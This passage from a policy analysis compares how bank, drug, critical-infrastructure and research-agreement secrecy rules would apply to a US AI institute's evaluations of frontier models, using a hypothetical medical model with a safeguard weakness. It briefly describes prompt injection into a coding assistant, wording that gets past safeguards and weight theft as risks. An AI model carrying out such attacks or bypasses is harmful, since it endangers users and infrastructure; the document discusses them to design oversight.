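However, what the developer may disclose depends heavily on who wrote it. The Federal Reserve's definition of CSI, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, excludes documents that a company prepared for its own business purposes and still holds, as long as they contain no CSI. The developer wrote the weakness report for its engineers, so it can publish its own copy. It can also publish the model and waive privilege in the memo.

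The developer can't publish the assessment or disclose its conclusions, and it couldn't have announced a favorable assessment on launch day either. If the developer's board minutes discuss both the weakness and the institute's criticism, the portion that would reveal the criticism is confidential supervisory information.

Whether the developer can share the monthly acceleration reports without permission depends on each rule's exact wording. Suppose its managers use the reports, but it writes them because the institute asked. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, the developer could argue that it prepared them for its own business. The OCC proposal adds the condition that the company did not prepare the information for a supervisor in response to supervision. These reports would not meet that condition, so the developer would need permission to show them to an investor, though it could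 still share the underlying figures from its own systems.

The developer may need outside help to fix the model. Under the OCC's current rule, *Persons and entities with access to OCC information; prohibition on dissemination* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the developer could show the assessment to a consultant working under a written contract. The consultant would have to agree in writing to keep the assessment confidential and use it only for that work.

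When the user sues, the developer must hand over its own copy of the weakness report like any other relevant business record. The assessment takes longer to obtain. The developer must notify the institute immediately, tell the user's lawyers to apply to the institute for it, and explain the rules to the court. If the institute claims the examination privilege, the user will probably get the count of 30 failures, because it is a fact. The opinion that the fix was inadequate stays secret unless the user shows good cause.

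The type of court matters too. The OCC's current rule lets a company disclose this material without the agency's approval only when a federal court orders it, but people often bring injury claims in state courts. If a state institute had written the assessment, state law could decide the question. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* describes how widely state laws differ. Michigan's highest court held in 1934 that a secrecy law for examiners did not stop state officers from testifying in court, while a Delaware statute strictly shields examination records.

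The user can't get the lawyers' memo, because giving it to a supervisor doesn't waive the privilege.

The institute can choose to share the file with the FTC, which can use it against the developer. Sharing the memo would not waive the privilege either, so the developer could still object if the FTC offered the memo as evidence. For bank data sent to antitrust agencies, the U.S. Code expressly preserves any privilege that "any agency or person may claim".

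### If the FDA's rules applied

Until April 15, the institute can't confirm that it is testing the model unless the developer has already announced it. After that, the institute releases its own work first. It must publish a summary of its reviews within 48 hours of approval, unless the summary needs redaction, and the full package, including the March 30 assessment, by May 15. The journalist would probably read the assessment online before the institute had to answer the FOIA request.

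That timetable applies to a drug with a new active ingredient. If the developer had only updated a model already on sale, the institute would not have to post the package until 30 days after the third FOIA request for it.

How much of the weakness report the journalist can get, and when, depends on whether a model is more like a drug or a vaccine. Under the vaccine rule, the full report is available from April 15, while under the drug rule the journalist can get a summary after that date but must wait years for most of the full report.

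In either case the developer would want to hide the exact wording that gets past the safeguard. That wording isn't a trade secret, because it isn't directly connected to how the developer makes the model. Under the vaccine rule, the developer would have to argue that the danger of misuse is an "extraordinary circumstance".

The model's weights would stay secret, much like a drug's formula. The acceleration figures, which resemble production data, would also stay secret for as long as the developer kept them confidential. The institute could publish an industry-wide average if that average didn't reveal any one company's figures.

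Under drug law, the institute could probably withhold the lawyers' memo from the journalist as confidential commercial information. But drug law has no equivalent of the banking rule that preserves privilege, so the developer has probably waived privilege by handing over the memo, and the user could demand it in the lawsuit.

The user can also demand the developer's copies of the weakness report and the acceleration data, if the data are relevant to the injury. A subpoena to the institute would produce less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA applies the same disclosure rules to a subpoena for its records as to a letter from the public, so the user would at first get only what the journalist could get.

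The FTC can get most of the file under a written agreement and use it against the developer. The main exception is trade secrets about a method or process, which the institute could not give to the FTC. This exception probably covers a description of an automated research system, but probably not a figure for how much that system speeds up research.

The disclosure rules put no limit on what the developer may say about its own documents or the assessment.

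### If the EMA's rules applied

The dates closely fit the EMA's procedure if the March 30 assessment counts as the EMA committee's opinion. The developer's redacted package would be due by April 29, and the agency would aim to publish the weakness report by June 14. The agency would publish its own assessment report soon after the April 15 decision, without commercially confidential details.

The developer could ask to black out the wording that gets past the safeguard, arguing that widespread misuse would hurt its business. But the factors listed in the European Medicines Agency's *policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products for human use* (2019) mostly concern competition, such as the state of the market and the novelty of the company's work. The developer might have a stronger case under the EU regulation on access to documents, which lets agencies withhold documents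 to protect public security.

The AI acceleration data and the lawyers' memo are not part of a trial report, so the agency would not publish them on its own initiative. It would not publish the model's weights either. Anyone could still request documents the agency held, but it could refuse in order to protect commercial interests or legal advice, unless an overriding public interest favored release. If the weakness report included an acceleration figure that did not affect the decision, the developer could ask the agency to redact it.

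The journalist could request the weakness report on May 1 without waiting for it to appear on the website. The website's terms are awkward for reporters because people who read a report on screen are not allowed to print, save or photograph it, and downloading one requires an address in the EU or help from someone who has one.

In the lawsuit, the user could demand the developer's own copy of the weakness report. The EMA's policy does not preserve privilege in the lawyers' memo, so an American court would probably treat the privilege as waived. The FTC could read the published documents like anyone else and use them as leads. The developer could discuss everything in the file.

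### The results side by side

The table leaves out the model itself, because none of the regimes would make its weights public.

| | PCII | Bank rules (CSI) | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the weakness report public? | Never, unless the developer agrees | No date now; after 25 years under the OCC proposal | Summary after April 15, full report years later (at once under the vaccine rule) | About June 14 |
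| When are the acceleration data public? | Probably not PCII, so Exemption 4 decides | Same as the weakness report | Not while they stay secret | Only on request, and the agency can refuse |
| When is the institute's assessment public? | Never where it repeats the submission; unclear for its own tests | Same as the weakness report | By May 15 | Soon after April 15 |
| Can the user get the developer's copy of the weakness report? | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
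| Can the user get the lawyers' memo? | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Can the FTC use the institute's file against the developer? | Not the submission, without consent | Yes, if the institute shares it | Yes, except secret methods | Yes, whatever it can obtain |
| May the developer discuss the assessment? | Yes | Not without permission | Yes | Yes |

Three differences matter most. Only the bank rules would stop the developer from telling the public what the institute concluded. Under the drug regulators' rules, the institute would publish its criticism within weeks of release, whereas under the bank rules it could keep that criticism secret for decades. Only the PCII rules would prevent the FTC from using the institute's copy of the weakness report against the developer that volunteered it.

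## Which features suit frontier AI evaluation, and which do not?

A government AI institute could borrow individual rules from these regimes, such as the critical infrastructure program's limit on regulatory use and the drug regulators' publication schedule. But each rule was developed for a particular industry and depends on facts that may not hold for AI. CAISI can't refuse to approve a model. It deals with a few companies, which replace their models within months, and some of what it learns would be dangerous no matter who had it.

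### What earlier proposals took from banks and drug regulators

People who compare AI developers with banks or drug companies have written more about the regulator's powers than about its secrecy. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that the law should bar companies from training the largest models unless they submit to supervisors, who could read internal documents, question staff and delay a release. He treats confidentiality mainly as a security problem, because supervisors who can see a developer's secrets become a target for hackers and need strong defenses against leaks and attacks. He doesn't discuss whether a developer could share its supervisor's findings with anyone.

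*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on his work, is more specific about what supervisors would need. They would want logs of a model's outputs, its written reasoning, and versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests. They probably wouldn't need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The essay also suggests that any inspection of a model's internals take place at the company's offices, for security.

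The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safe before Sale* (2023), and the AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), look to the FDA for ways to check AI systems before companies release them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the AI Now report when they propose FDA-style control over each stage of a model's development. These writers are drawn to the FDA's power to keep a product off the market, which its disclosure rules also depend on.

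Two other proposals deal with confidentiality directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would sort information by recipient. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all learn about risks and safeguards, but only governments would learn how a company built its model. A company would have to contribute information to receive any. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the rules that make banks hold more capital when risks build up across the industry. It is unusual in treating the government itself as a threat to the companies that report to it.

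### Limiting how the government uses what it learns

The best argument for a use restriction like PCII's is that the government gives up very little. If fear of the FTC would otherwise have kept a developer quiet about a safeguard weakness, the FTC loses nothing when the government promises not to use the report against the developer. The institute gets a chance to see the weakness fixed, and to check whether other companies' models have it too.

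That argument is weaker for AI than for dams. A dam safety regulator that can't use the PCII copy of an engineers' report can demand the report from the owner, because it has the power to inspect dams. No federal agency routinely inspects AI safeguards. The FTC could demand documents in an investigation, but it would first need a reason to investigate, and the volunteered report might be the only reason it has. The same rule could therefore give an AI developer something close to immunity.

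The restriction could also cause trouble if Congress later gave the institute power to block or recall models. PCII protection never expires, and the department's regulation bans even indirect regulatory use. Suppose a developer voluntarily reports a weakness in a safeguard in 2027, the institute gains those powers in 2028, and the same weakness appears in the developer's next model. The institute's staff would still know about the report, so if they order a test of that safeguard, the developer can argue that they used the report to decide where to look.

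A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could bar agencies from using volunteered material as evidence for penalties over past conduct, while letting the institute use it to decide what to test next and to prevent serious harm. The developer in the medical example could then tell the institute about the dangerous drug doses without giving the FTC evidence it could use to seek a penalty, but it might still have to stop selling the model.

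For many developers the second risk is the bigger one, since losing a flagship product for a month could cost far more than a fine. An exception for serious harm therefore needs limits. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes some for the current federal review. Officials who want to restrict a model after the review period should have to name their legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to a different government body.

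Mehta proposes a statute that lists the purposes for which agencies may use reported data and penalizes any other use. He worries that companies could build a reporting system with a friendly government and a hostile one could later inherit it. One of his remedies is to make the system lapse unless Congress renews it. But when CISA 2015 lapsed, new reports were no longer protected, even though agencies could still ask for them. An expiry date protects developers only if it ends the government's data collection and keeps the protection for data already reported.

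The choice of who receives the reports also creates a conflict within these proposals. Kolt and colleagues list the FTC and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, among possible recipients in the US government. Mehta would make the bureau the legal point of intake. Both want reports to reach agencies that can act on them, but a developer might hesitate to volunteer a weakness to an agency that can stop it from selling its model abroad.

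### What the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute shows about that fear

A public dispute in 2026 showed how the government can use its position against an AI developer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions.

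Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

The government's four-page memo justifying the designation suggests what a developer might fear from sharing information, because it relied partly on private conversations. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic had offered in a negotiating meeting to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department called it in real time. The memo presented this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about a military operation.

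Earlier favorable assessments didn't protect Anthropic either. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Its records contain no finding of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. A developer could reasonably conclude that a favorable government assessment would give it little protection once officials were angry with it.

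But this is weak evidence about evaluation. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and the court's account doesn't describe it using test results that Anthropic had given CAISI. A PCII-style rule would probably not have helped, because the memo relied on contract talks and press statements, not on volunteered security reports. The government also had an argument unrelated to punishing criticism. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses.

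The courts haven't settled the matter. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation made under a different law, finding that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

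In April, while Anthropic was suing the government, it briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. This shows that a company in a bitter dispute with one part of the government can still share with other parts. But Anthropic had strong reasons to repair the relationship, so its example doesn't prove that developers will share in all circumstances.

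The export-control order of June 2026 is closer to what a developer would fear from an evaluation, because it concerned a safeguard weakness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government was worried about ways to bypass the safeguards on two Anthropic models. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that other models had them too. The order was a private letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models.

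The letter came from the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. Just Security describes no link between the letter and CAISI's tests. But CAISI, which asks developers to reveal weaknesses, reports to the same secretary as the officials who can shut down a model over such a weakness. A use restriction that applied only to transfers between departments would not cover information passed between CAISI and those officials.

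### Should the institute control what developers say about its findings?

When Anthropic brought one of the two models back, it announced that CAISI had tested the model's old and new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the institute's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Readers could not check this statement against a CAISI report, because the institute had been told to stop publishing its reports. Anthropic would have needed permission to make that statement under the bank rules.

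The best case for giving the institute control of its findings is that if developers are free to quote assessments and the institute publishes nothing, the public will hear mainly about the good ones. Developers will use the institute's name to advertise, and its staff may come under pressure to write lines that companies can use. De Mooy suggests that letting companies say their models have completed the federal review would give them a reason to take part. That might well work, but customers could easily mistake a completed review for a passed one.

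The bank rules would go too far in the other direction. Supervisors hide bad findings partly to prevent runs. Customers can leave an AI developer too, but they can't withdraw its models or its computers overnight. Mehta makes the related point that AI has no market in which counterparties continuously reprice a company's risk. A developer that depended heavily on short-term borrowing might be more exposed, but the danger is much less widespread than in banking.

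A ban on discussing findings could also conflict with a developer's legal duties. Suppose the institute tells the developer in the medical example that its fix fails in 30 of 100 attempts. Hospitals that use the model would want to know, and the developer might have a legal duty to warn them. If its shares trade publicly, it might also have to tell investors. It could get around the ban by repeating the test and announcing its own result, as a bank can discuss its own loans, but until then the model would keep recommending dangerous doses.

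Courts might also strike down a ban imposed by law. Mark and Scher argue that if the government classified AI research, courts would treat this as a prior restraint on speech, which is lawful only when the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Their argument concerns research, not government assessments, and a developer that accepted limits in a voluntary agreement would find it harder to object. Still, a law forbidding a company to repeat what the government said about its product would invite the same challenge.

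A rule against selective quotation would deal with most of the problem. The institute could write a short, publishable summary of each assessment, and developers could release all of it or none of it. They would need permission only to reveal details that would help someone repeat an attack. A company with a bad summary could still withhold it, but customers could ask for it, and the company, unlike a bank, would be free to answer.

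### Keeping legal privilege

The rule that lets a bank show its supervisor a lawyer's memo without losing privilege needs the least adaptation. It doesn't depend on how quickly models change, how many developers there are or whether the institute can block a release. Plaintiffs lose little, because without the rule a careful developer would not give the institute the memo.

The rule would matter most after a break-in or a serious failure, because companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation so that the report is privileged. Those reports may explain better than any test how a safeguard failed in practice.

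Developers might abuse the new rule by running ordinary safety tests through their lawyers, calling the results privileged, and showing them to the institute while keeping them from injured users. They can already try to make test results privileged this way, but the rule would also let them get credit with the government for being open. Courts could limit the abuse by refusing to treat routine testing as legal advice. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the user who took the dangerous dose could still question the developer's engineers under oath about when they learned of the flaw.

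Kolt and colleagues suggest going further if reporting becomes mandatory, with "safe harbors" that shield companies from liability for participating. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. A safe harbor might reduce that deterrent, but it takes away legal claims that the privilege rule leaves to injured users. If it covered the flaw as well as the act of reporting it, a company could reduce its liability by telling the government about a danger that it then failed to fix.

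### Publishing without an approval date

Drug regulators publish after they decide whether to approve a drug, so the secrecy ends on a date that neither the regulator nor the company can easily move. An AI institute with no licensing power makes no such decision, so it can't use one to set when secrecy ends.

Public release is the obvious substitute because it is easy to observe, and some of the commercial secrecy has gone once rivals can test the model. But a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never sell it, and a rule tied to release would not cover that use. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks are likely to come from internal use, especially in AI research. The European regulator solved a similar problem by also publishing reports on applications that companies withdraw.

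The end of the voluntary government review under the June 2026 order could serve as another trigger. De Mooy wants each review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as "proceed" or "limited deployment", with written reasons. If the government adopted this proposal, the institute would have something close to an approval date. Officials could also publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, which would reveal very little about any one model.

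The harder problem is that testing is voluntary. Every company that wants to sell a new drug in Europe has to accept the EMA's publication policy, so publication doesn't put any one applicant at a disadvantage. If CAISI published every assessment, developers could avoid the risk of bad publicity by not submitting their models, and the least cautious would have the most reason to do so. When the FDA asked drug companies to volunteer their trial reports for publication, only one agreed.

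A finding's age is also a poor guide to whether it is safe to publish. Test results may lose their commercial value within months, once the developer has replaced the model, so the 25 years in the OCC's proposal would be far too long for them. But a prompt that draws out instructions for a biological weapon may work on the next model too, and the instructions could stay dangerous for longer than 25 years. An institute would do better to publish its conclusions on a short fixed schedule and hold back dangerous details until a qualified expert has judged them harmless.

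Test questions need their own confidentiality rule. A drug regulator can publish a trial's methods without spoiling the next trial, because publication doesn't change how patients' bodies respond to a drug. But if an AI institute published its test questions, developers could train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean less. The institute could publish what it tested for and how the model did, but it would have to keep secret any questions it planned to reuse.

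### Making developers justify each redaction

The EMA makes companies justify every passage they want to redact, and very little is redacted on commercial grounds. By contrast, the US government says it can't separate a single releasable page from its records on the federal AI framework. People who have to justify each redaction usually find that they can release most of the document.

This process should transfer well to commercial secrets. A developer could explain that a paragraph reveals its training method, and the institute could check whether the company had already described that method in public. But the process is slow, and the company may have changed the model before the review ends. The transcripts from a single evaluation could also run to many thousands of pages. The institute could save much work by writing its report in two parts from the start, a main report and an unpublished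 annex containing the dangerous details, and reviewing only the main report line by line.

The European approach fails for information that could be misused, because the test is whether release would hurt the company, and the company argues its own case. Releasing a method for getting past a safeguard would mostly put people outside the company at risk. The developer might not care much about a prompt that no longer works on its own model but still works on a competitor's. It might also be too willing to call an embarrassing result dangerous. The institute, or experts who don't work for the company, would have to judge whether release would be dangerous.

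Wrongful disclosure can also do more harm in AI evaluation. If the EMA wrongly releases a detail about a laboratory test, a rival gains some advantage, but an institute that wrongly releases a working attack on several models can't take it back, and the companies may need weeks to fix their models. So it makes sense to publish commercial information unless the company shows that doing so would cause harm, but to withhold attack details until a reviewer clears them. The reviewer should also check the report as a whole, since several details that look harmless separately may together reveal the method.

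### Punishing leaks

Criminal penalties are the most familiar protection and the easiest to copy. They are most useful against officials who might take secrets to a new job. This is a serious concern in AI because the institutes hire from a small pool of specialists whom the companies also want to hire. An evaluator who has seen two developers' unreleased models would be valuable to a third developer.

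Penalties do much less to prevent the worst leak, the theft of a model's weights. The threat of a year in an American prison doesn't deter a foreign intelligence service. Once thieves have copied the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A leaked bank rating goes out of date, and a dam's owner can repair the floodgates, but a developer can't patch or switch off a stolen copy of its model.

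Compensation wouldn't repair the damage either. If the government had to pay the developer for a theft, it would have a good reason to take care, but anyone the thieves attacked with the model would get nothing. The best protection is for the institute never to hold the weights, and the breach of the OCC's email supports this. Evaluators can usually work on the developer's servers, and an institute that must inspect the weights can do so on the developer's premises.

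Penalties can also deter an official from reporting a serious danger that they believe the institute is ignoring. The critical infrastructure rules let employees take protected information to the inspector general, and an AI institute would need at least a similar channel. The need would be greater if the institute published little, because outsiders could not notice what it had missed. Some security failures also involve no deliberate leak. Agencies could punish careless handling under their own disciplinary rules, but collecting less information and deleting it sooner would help more.

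### AI acceleration data

Nobody designed these rules for AI acceleration data. The figures are sensitive mainly because they reveal one company's pace, while the public's interest is mostly in the industry's overall pace. Publishing aggregates therefore looks like a natural compromise.

A government would still need each company's own figures. Wills wants supervisors to know about unannounced capability gains and how developers use AI tools in their own work. An industry average would hide the case that should worry officials most, in which one company's research suddenly speeds up and the others' doesn't. Giving governments more information than the public is also an established idea. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes a commitment by leading developers to share with trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that they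 can't make public.

The case for publishing at least something is that legislators deciding how quickly to act, and other governments deciding how worried to be, currently depend on whatever the companies choose to announce. Companies may exaggerate these figures to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation.

Aggregates protect companies only when enough companies report. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six American companies at the frontier. Suppose three report the share of their research work that AI does, and the institute publishes an average of 60%. A company whose own figure is 40% can multiply the average by three, subtract 40 and halve the result to learn that its two rivals average 70%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

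Changes in membership reveal even more. If three companies average 50% in March, and a fourth joins in April and the average rises to 55%, the newcomer's figure is about 70%, assuming the other three haven't changed much. People outside the industry can do this sum too. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar problem with anonymized safety reports, since readers may recognize a developer from the evaluations it ran. They would still give governments the names, and use anonymity mainly for reports to other developers and outside experts.

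Antitrust practice gives a rough idea of what a safe aggregate would require. For years, American antitrust agencies had guidance under which they generally did not challenge surveys of health-care prices and wages if an outside party ran the survey, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, no provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, and the data were more than three months old. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023 as too permissive. Frontier AI data might not meet even the old standard, because one or two companies could easily account for more than half of any total weighted by computing power.

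Mehta's proposal shows how hard this is to avoid. He would score each model by multiplying its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1, where the industry's leading model scores 1. A public index would then track how quickly the total for the leading companies was rising. The index would measure the risk from models that developers use internally, not the pace of their research, but it raises the same question about secrecy. If one model led on both autonomy and reach, its score would equal its effective training compute, which companies guard closely. Publishing only the rate of change hides the totals, but a sudden jump would still point to whichever company had just finished a large model.

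An institute could make the published figures even less precise. It could give a broad range, such as "between a quarter and a half", or say only whether the pace had risen or fallen since the last report. It could also wait six months to publish, though in this industry that might be too late to be useful. It would also have to make companies measure the same thing. One developer's "share of code written by AI" may include lines that another would leave out, and averaging such figures would protect confidentiality without informing the public.

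Nobody knows how publication would affect competition. Companies might feel more pressure to go faster if the figures showed that everyone was speeding up, and less if they showed that rumors about a rival's progress were exaggerated. Until there are more companies or better ways to blur the numbers, an institute should probably keep each company's figures secret, publish broad ranges after a delay, and decide in advance which officials it will tell if one company's figures suddenly jump.

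## Which protections could an AI institute use without a new law?

CAISI could get two useful protections from existing laws. It could arrange for some of what developers submit to qualify as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), and it could sign its testing agreements under the law on cooperative research, which can protect even the results that government evaluators produce. Only PCII status limits what regulators may do with the material, and neither law reliably keeps a developer's own records out of a lawsuit.

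### Could a developer submit test results as PCII?

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) rules don't exclude AI companies. The information must be nonpublic and relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a "protected system". The Code of Federal Regulations defines a protected system as one that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility, and the definition expressly includes software.

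Suppose electricity companies maintain their control software with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant's developer discovers that hidden text in a file can make it insert malicious code. A report on that flaw should qualify, because it describes how someone could attack a system the grid relies on. In a similar case in July 2025, an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*. Only a syntax error stopped the code from running.

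The argument is weaker for a model the developer hasn't released, since no power company depends on it. The developer could point out that its current models share the flaw, or that the new model will replace one that utilities already use. It could also argue that the definition covers any software, because its second half lists computers and programs without mentioning critical infrastructure again, but a court would more likely treat that list as examples of systems that infrastructure depends on.

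A result about biological weapons is harder to fit within the definition. If a model with its safeguards removed can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the threat is to people rather than to a power station or a computer network. An epidemic could overwhelm hospitals, but that seems too remote to make the result information about hospital security. The developer has a better argument if the result shows how to get past a safeguard on a model that hospitals already use, because the definition covers the "compromise" of a protected system through an attack or similar conduct that threatens public health. Tricking the model into giving the instructions could count as such a compromise. The same report would probably fall outside CISA 2015.

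AI acceleration data would almost certainly not qualify for protection under the regulation. The regulation treats business-sensitive material as nonpublic when it is submitted with security information, but acceleration data is unrelated to security.

### Could CAISI receive the submission?

CAISI could receive PCII submissions if the program manager at the cybersecurity agency, CISA, designated a CAISI employee to receive them. Normally, only the program manager can validate the submissions.

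CAISI could avoid a separate review of each report by asking the program manager to approve a category in advance, such as "safeguard weaknesses in AI models used by critical infrastructure". CISA says a federal program can collect information this way once CISA has appointed someone in that program to receive it. This would require an agreement between two agencies but no new law.

The arrangement would have drawbacks. The CAISI employee would have to pass the reports to the PCII office, so a second agency would hold the developer's secrets. The regulation also describes PCII as information submitted to CISA "for its use", which suggests that a report useful only for CAISI's research might not qualify. CAISI's evaluators would have to meet the PCII program's conditions for access. CAISI would also need the developer's consent to publish a report that identified the developer as the source.

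### What would designating AI as critical infrastructure change?

The federal government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed in 2026 that the president add it. The proposed sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, specialized chips and the systems that deliver AI to customers. The designation would give the industry a lead federal agency, a place in national risk planning and common security standards.

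The proposal doesn't mention PCII, and the PCII test is based on how much damage the loss of a system would do, not on the list of sectors. But a designation would make it much harder for CISA to say that a leading model fails that test. It would not make AI acceleration data count as security information, or protect results that CAISI's own evaluators produce.

The designation could also replace some voluntary reports with compulsory ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants it to bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA. Those compulsory reports couldn't become PCII, although the 2022 law has its own confidentiality rules.

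The president may not agree to create an AI sector. In 2024 the White House declined to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts a fight over which agency would lead an AI sector, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. ANCHOR-CI, a program that began in July 2026, offers a quicker route because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Joining the information technology sector would probably help a developer that wants PCII protection about as much as a new sector would.

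### Why the bank and drug rules are out of reach

CAISI can't use the bank rules just by calling its work supervision. Exemption 8 extends to reports that others prepare for a bank supervisor's use, so it might cover CAISI's work if a supervisor asked it to test a model as part of a bank examination. It wouldn't cover CAISI's tests of the same model for its own purposes. The banking law on legal privilege is also limited to specific agencies.

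The FDA's secrecy provisions likewise cover only material it obtains through its own reviews. If a developer sought approval to sell a diagnostic model as a medical device, the provisions would protect the FDA's file on the model but not CAISI's.

### Cooperative research agreements

NIST is a federal laboratory as well as a standards agency, so it can sign cooperative research and development agreements for joint projects with outside partners. The government contributes staff, facilities or equipment but no money, and the partner contributes its own resources. The U.S. Code section *Cooperative research and development agreements* sets two confidentiality rules for these agreements.

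The first protection bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from the partner during the work. The rule uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential information, but it requires the laboratory to withhold that information, which Exemption 4 only permits. The rule has no time limit. The information doesn't have to relate to security, so the rule could cover AI acceleration data if the project included measuring AI's contribution to research.

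The second rule covers the results, including those that government staff produce. The laboratory's director may exempt a result from FOIA for up to five years if it would have been confidential had it come from the partner. This fills a gap in Exemption 4 and the PCII rules. In the medical example, CAISI could withhold its own count of dangerous answers without having to argue that the count came from the developer. But the director doesn't have to grant the exemption, so a developer should ask for it in the agreement.

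Five years of protection may be too short for a method of getting weapons instructions from an AI model. Since December 2024, agencies have been able to extend the protection to 30 years in total if the information might need that long "to reach commercialization". That condition suits a reactor design much better than a weakness in a model's safeguards, which nobody plans to commercialize. If a result were still dangerous after five years, CAISI would have to classify it or find another exemption.

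The law also doesn't specify whether passing information to another agency counts as disclosing it. It doesn't limit how the government uses the information, and it has no rule on lawsuits or legal privilege.

Some of its other terms are awkward for an evaluator. A laboratory may accept money and staff from its partner, but CAISI should refuse both if it wants people to trust its results. The laboratory must also offer the partner an option on an exclusive license, in an agreed field, for inventions its employees make during the project. If CAISI's staff invented a better way to test safeguards while working with one developer, that developer might be able to keep its rivals from using the method. The government would normally keep the right to use it.

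### Do CAISI's testing agreements take this form?

At least two of the US institute's agreements with AI developers are apparently memoranda of understanding (MOUs). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) uses that term for the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in May 2026 that both partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST calls its newer arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI simply "agreements".

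CAISI does use cooperative research agreements elsewhere, and identifies them as such. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one in March with a nonprofit that writes software for evaluating a model or dataset while its contents stay confidential. That technique could protect developers in a different way, by reducing the amount of confidential information the government holds and could leak.

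The law covers "any agreement" that meets its conditions, whatever its title. The developers' agreements might qualify, since they provide for joint research as well as testing. An agreement that covered only routine tests would be less likely to qualify. Each agency must keep a record of its cooperative research agreements, so NIST could easily say whether the developers' agreements are among them. If they aren't, CAISI could offer to sign new ones under the law, which is probably the simplest improvement it could make on its own.

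### What a contract can and can't promise

A written promise of confidentiality can help a developer's case under Exemption 4, and it can also cover people outside CAISI. The agreement could require every agency that takes part in the tests to sign before its staff see anything. The commerce secretary could sign for the whole department, which would also cover the officials who control exports.

Those officials might still be free to act. Courts don't read a contract as giving up the government's power to regulate unless it does so unmistakably, and the person who signed it must have had the authority to make that promise. Even after a clear breach, the developer usually couldn't get a court order enforcing the contract against the government. A memorandum of understanding may protect the developer even less, because many state that they aren't legally binding.

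CAISI also may not be able to keep a promise to delete everything after 30 days, because federal agencies can destroy their records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. The parties can avoid the problem by leaving the transcripts on the developer's servers, so that CAISI never has a copy to delete.

A contract can't defeat a subpoena. If the injured user in the medical example demands CAISI's file, CAISI can keep a promise to warn the developer, refuse to hand anything over voluntarily and ask the judge for a protective order. It can resist more firmly in state court, because state judges generally can't enforce subpoenas against federal agencies. The user would have to challenge the refusal in federal court. None of this helps if the user demands the developer's own copy. A contract also doesn't reliably preserve privilege in a lawyer's memo, although the federal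 appeals court in New York has left open whether an explicit confidentiality agreement might preserve it.

The Commerce Department could make some of these promises firmer by writing them into a regulation. A federal law lets each department make binding rules for the custody and use of its own records. A rule could therefore bar export-control officials from using information a developer volunteered for testing. But the same law expressly doesn't authorize withholding information from the public, so the rule couldn't create a new FOIA exemption.

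### What needs Congress

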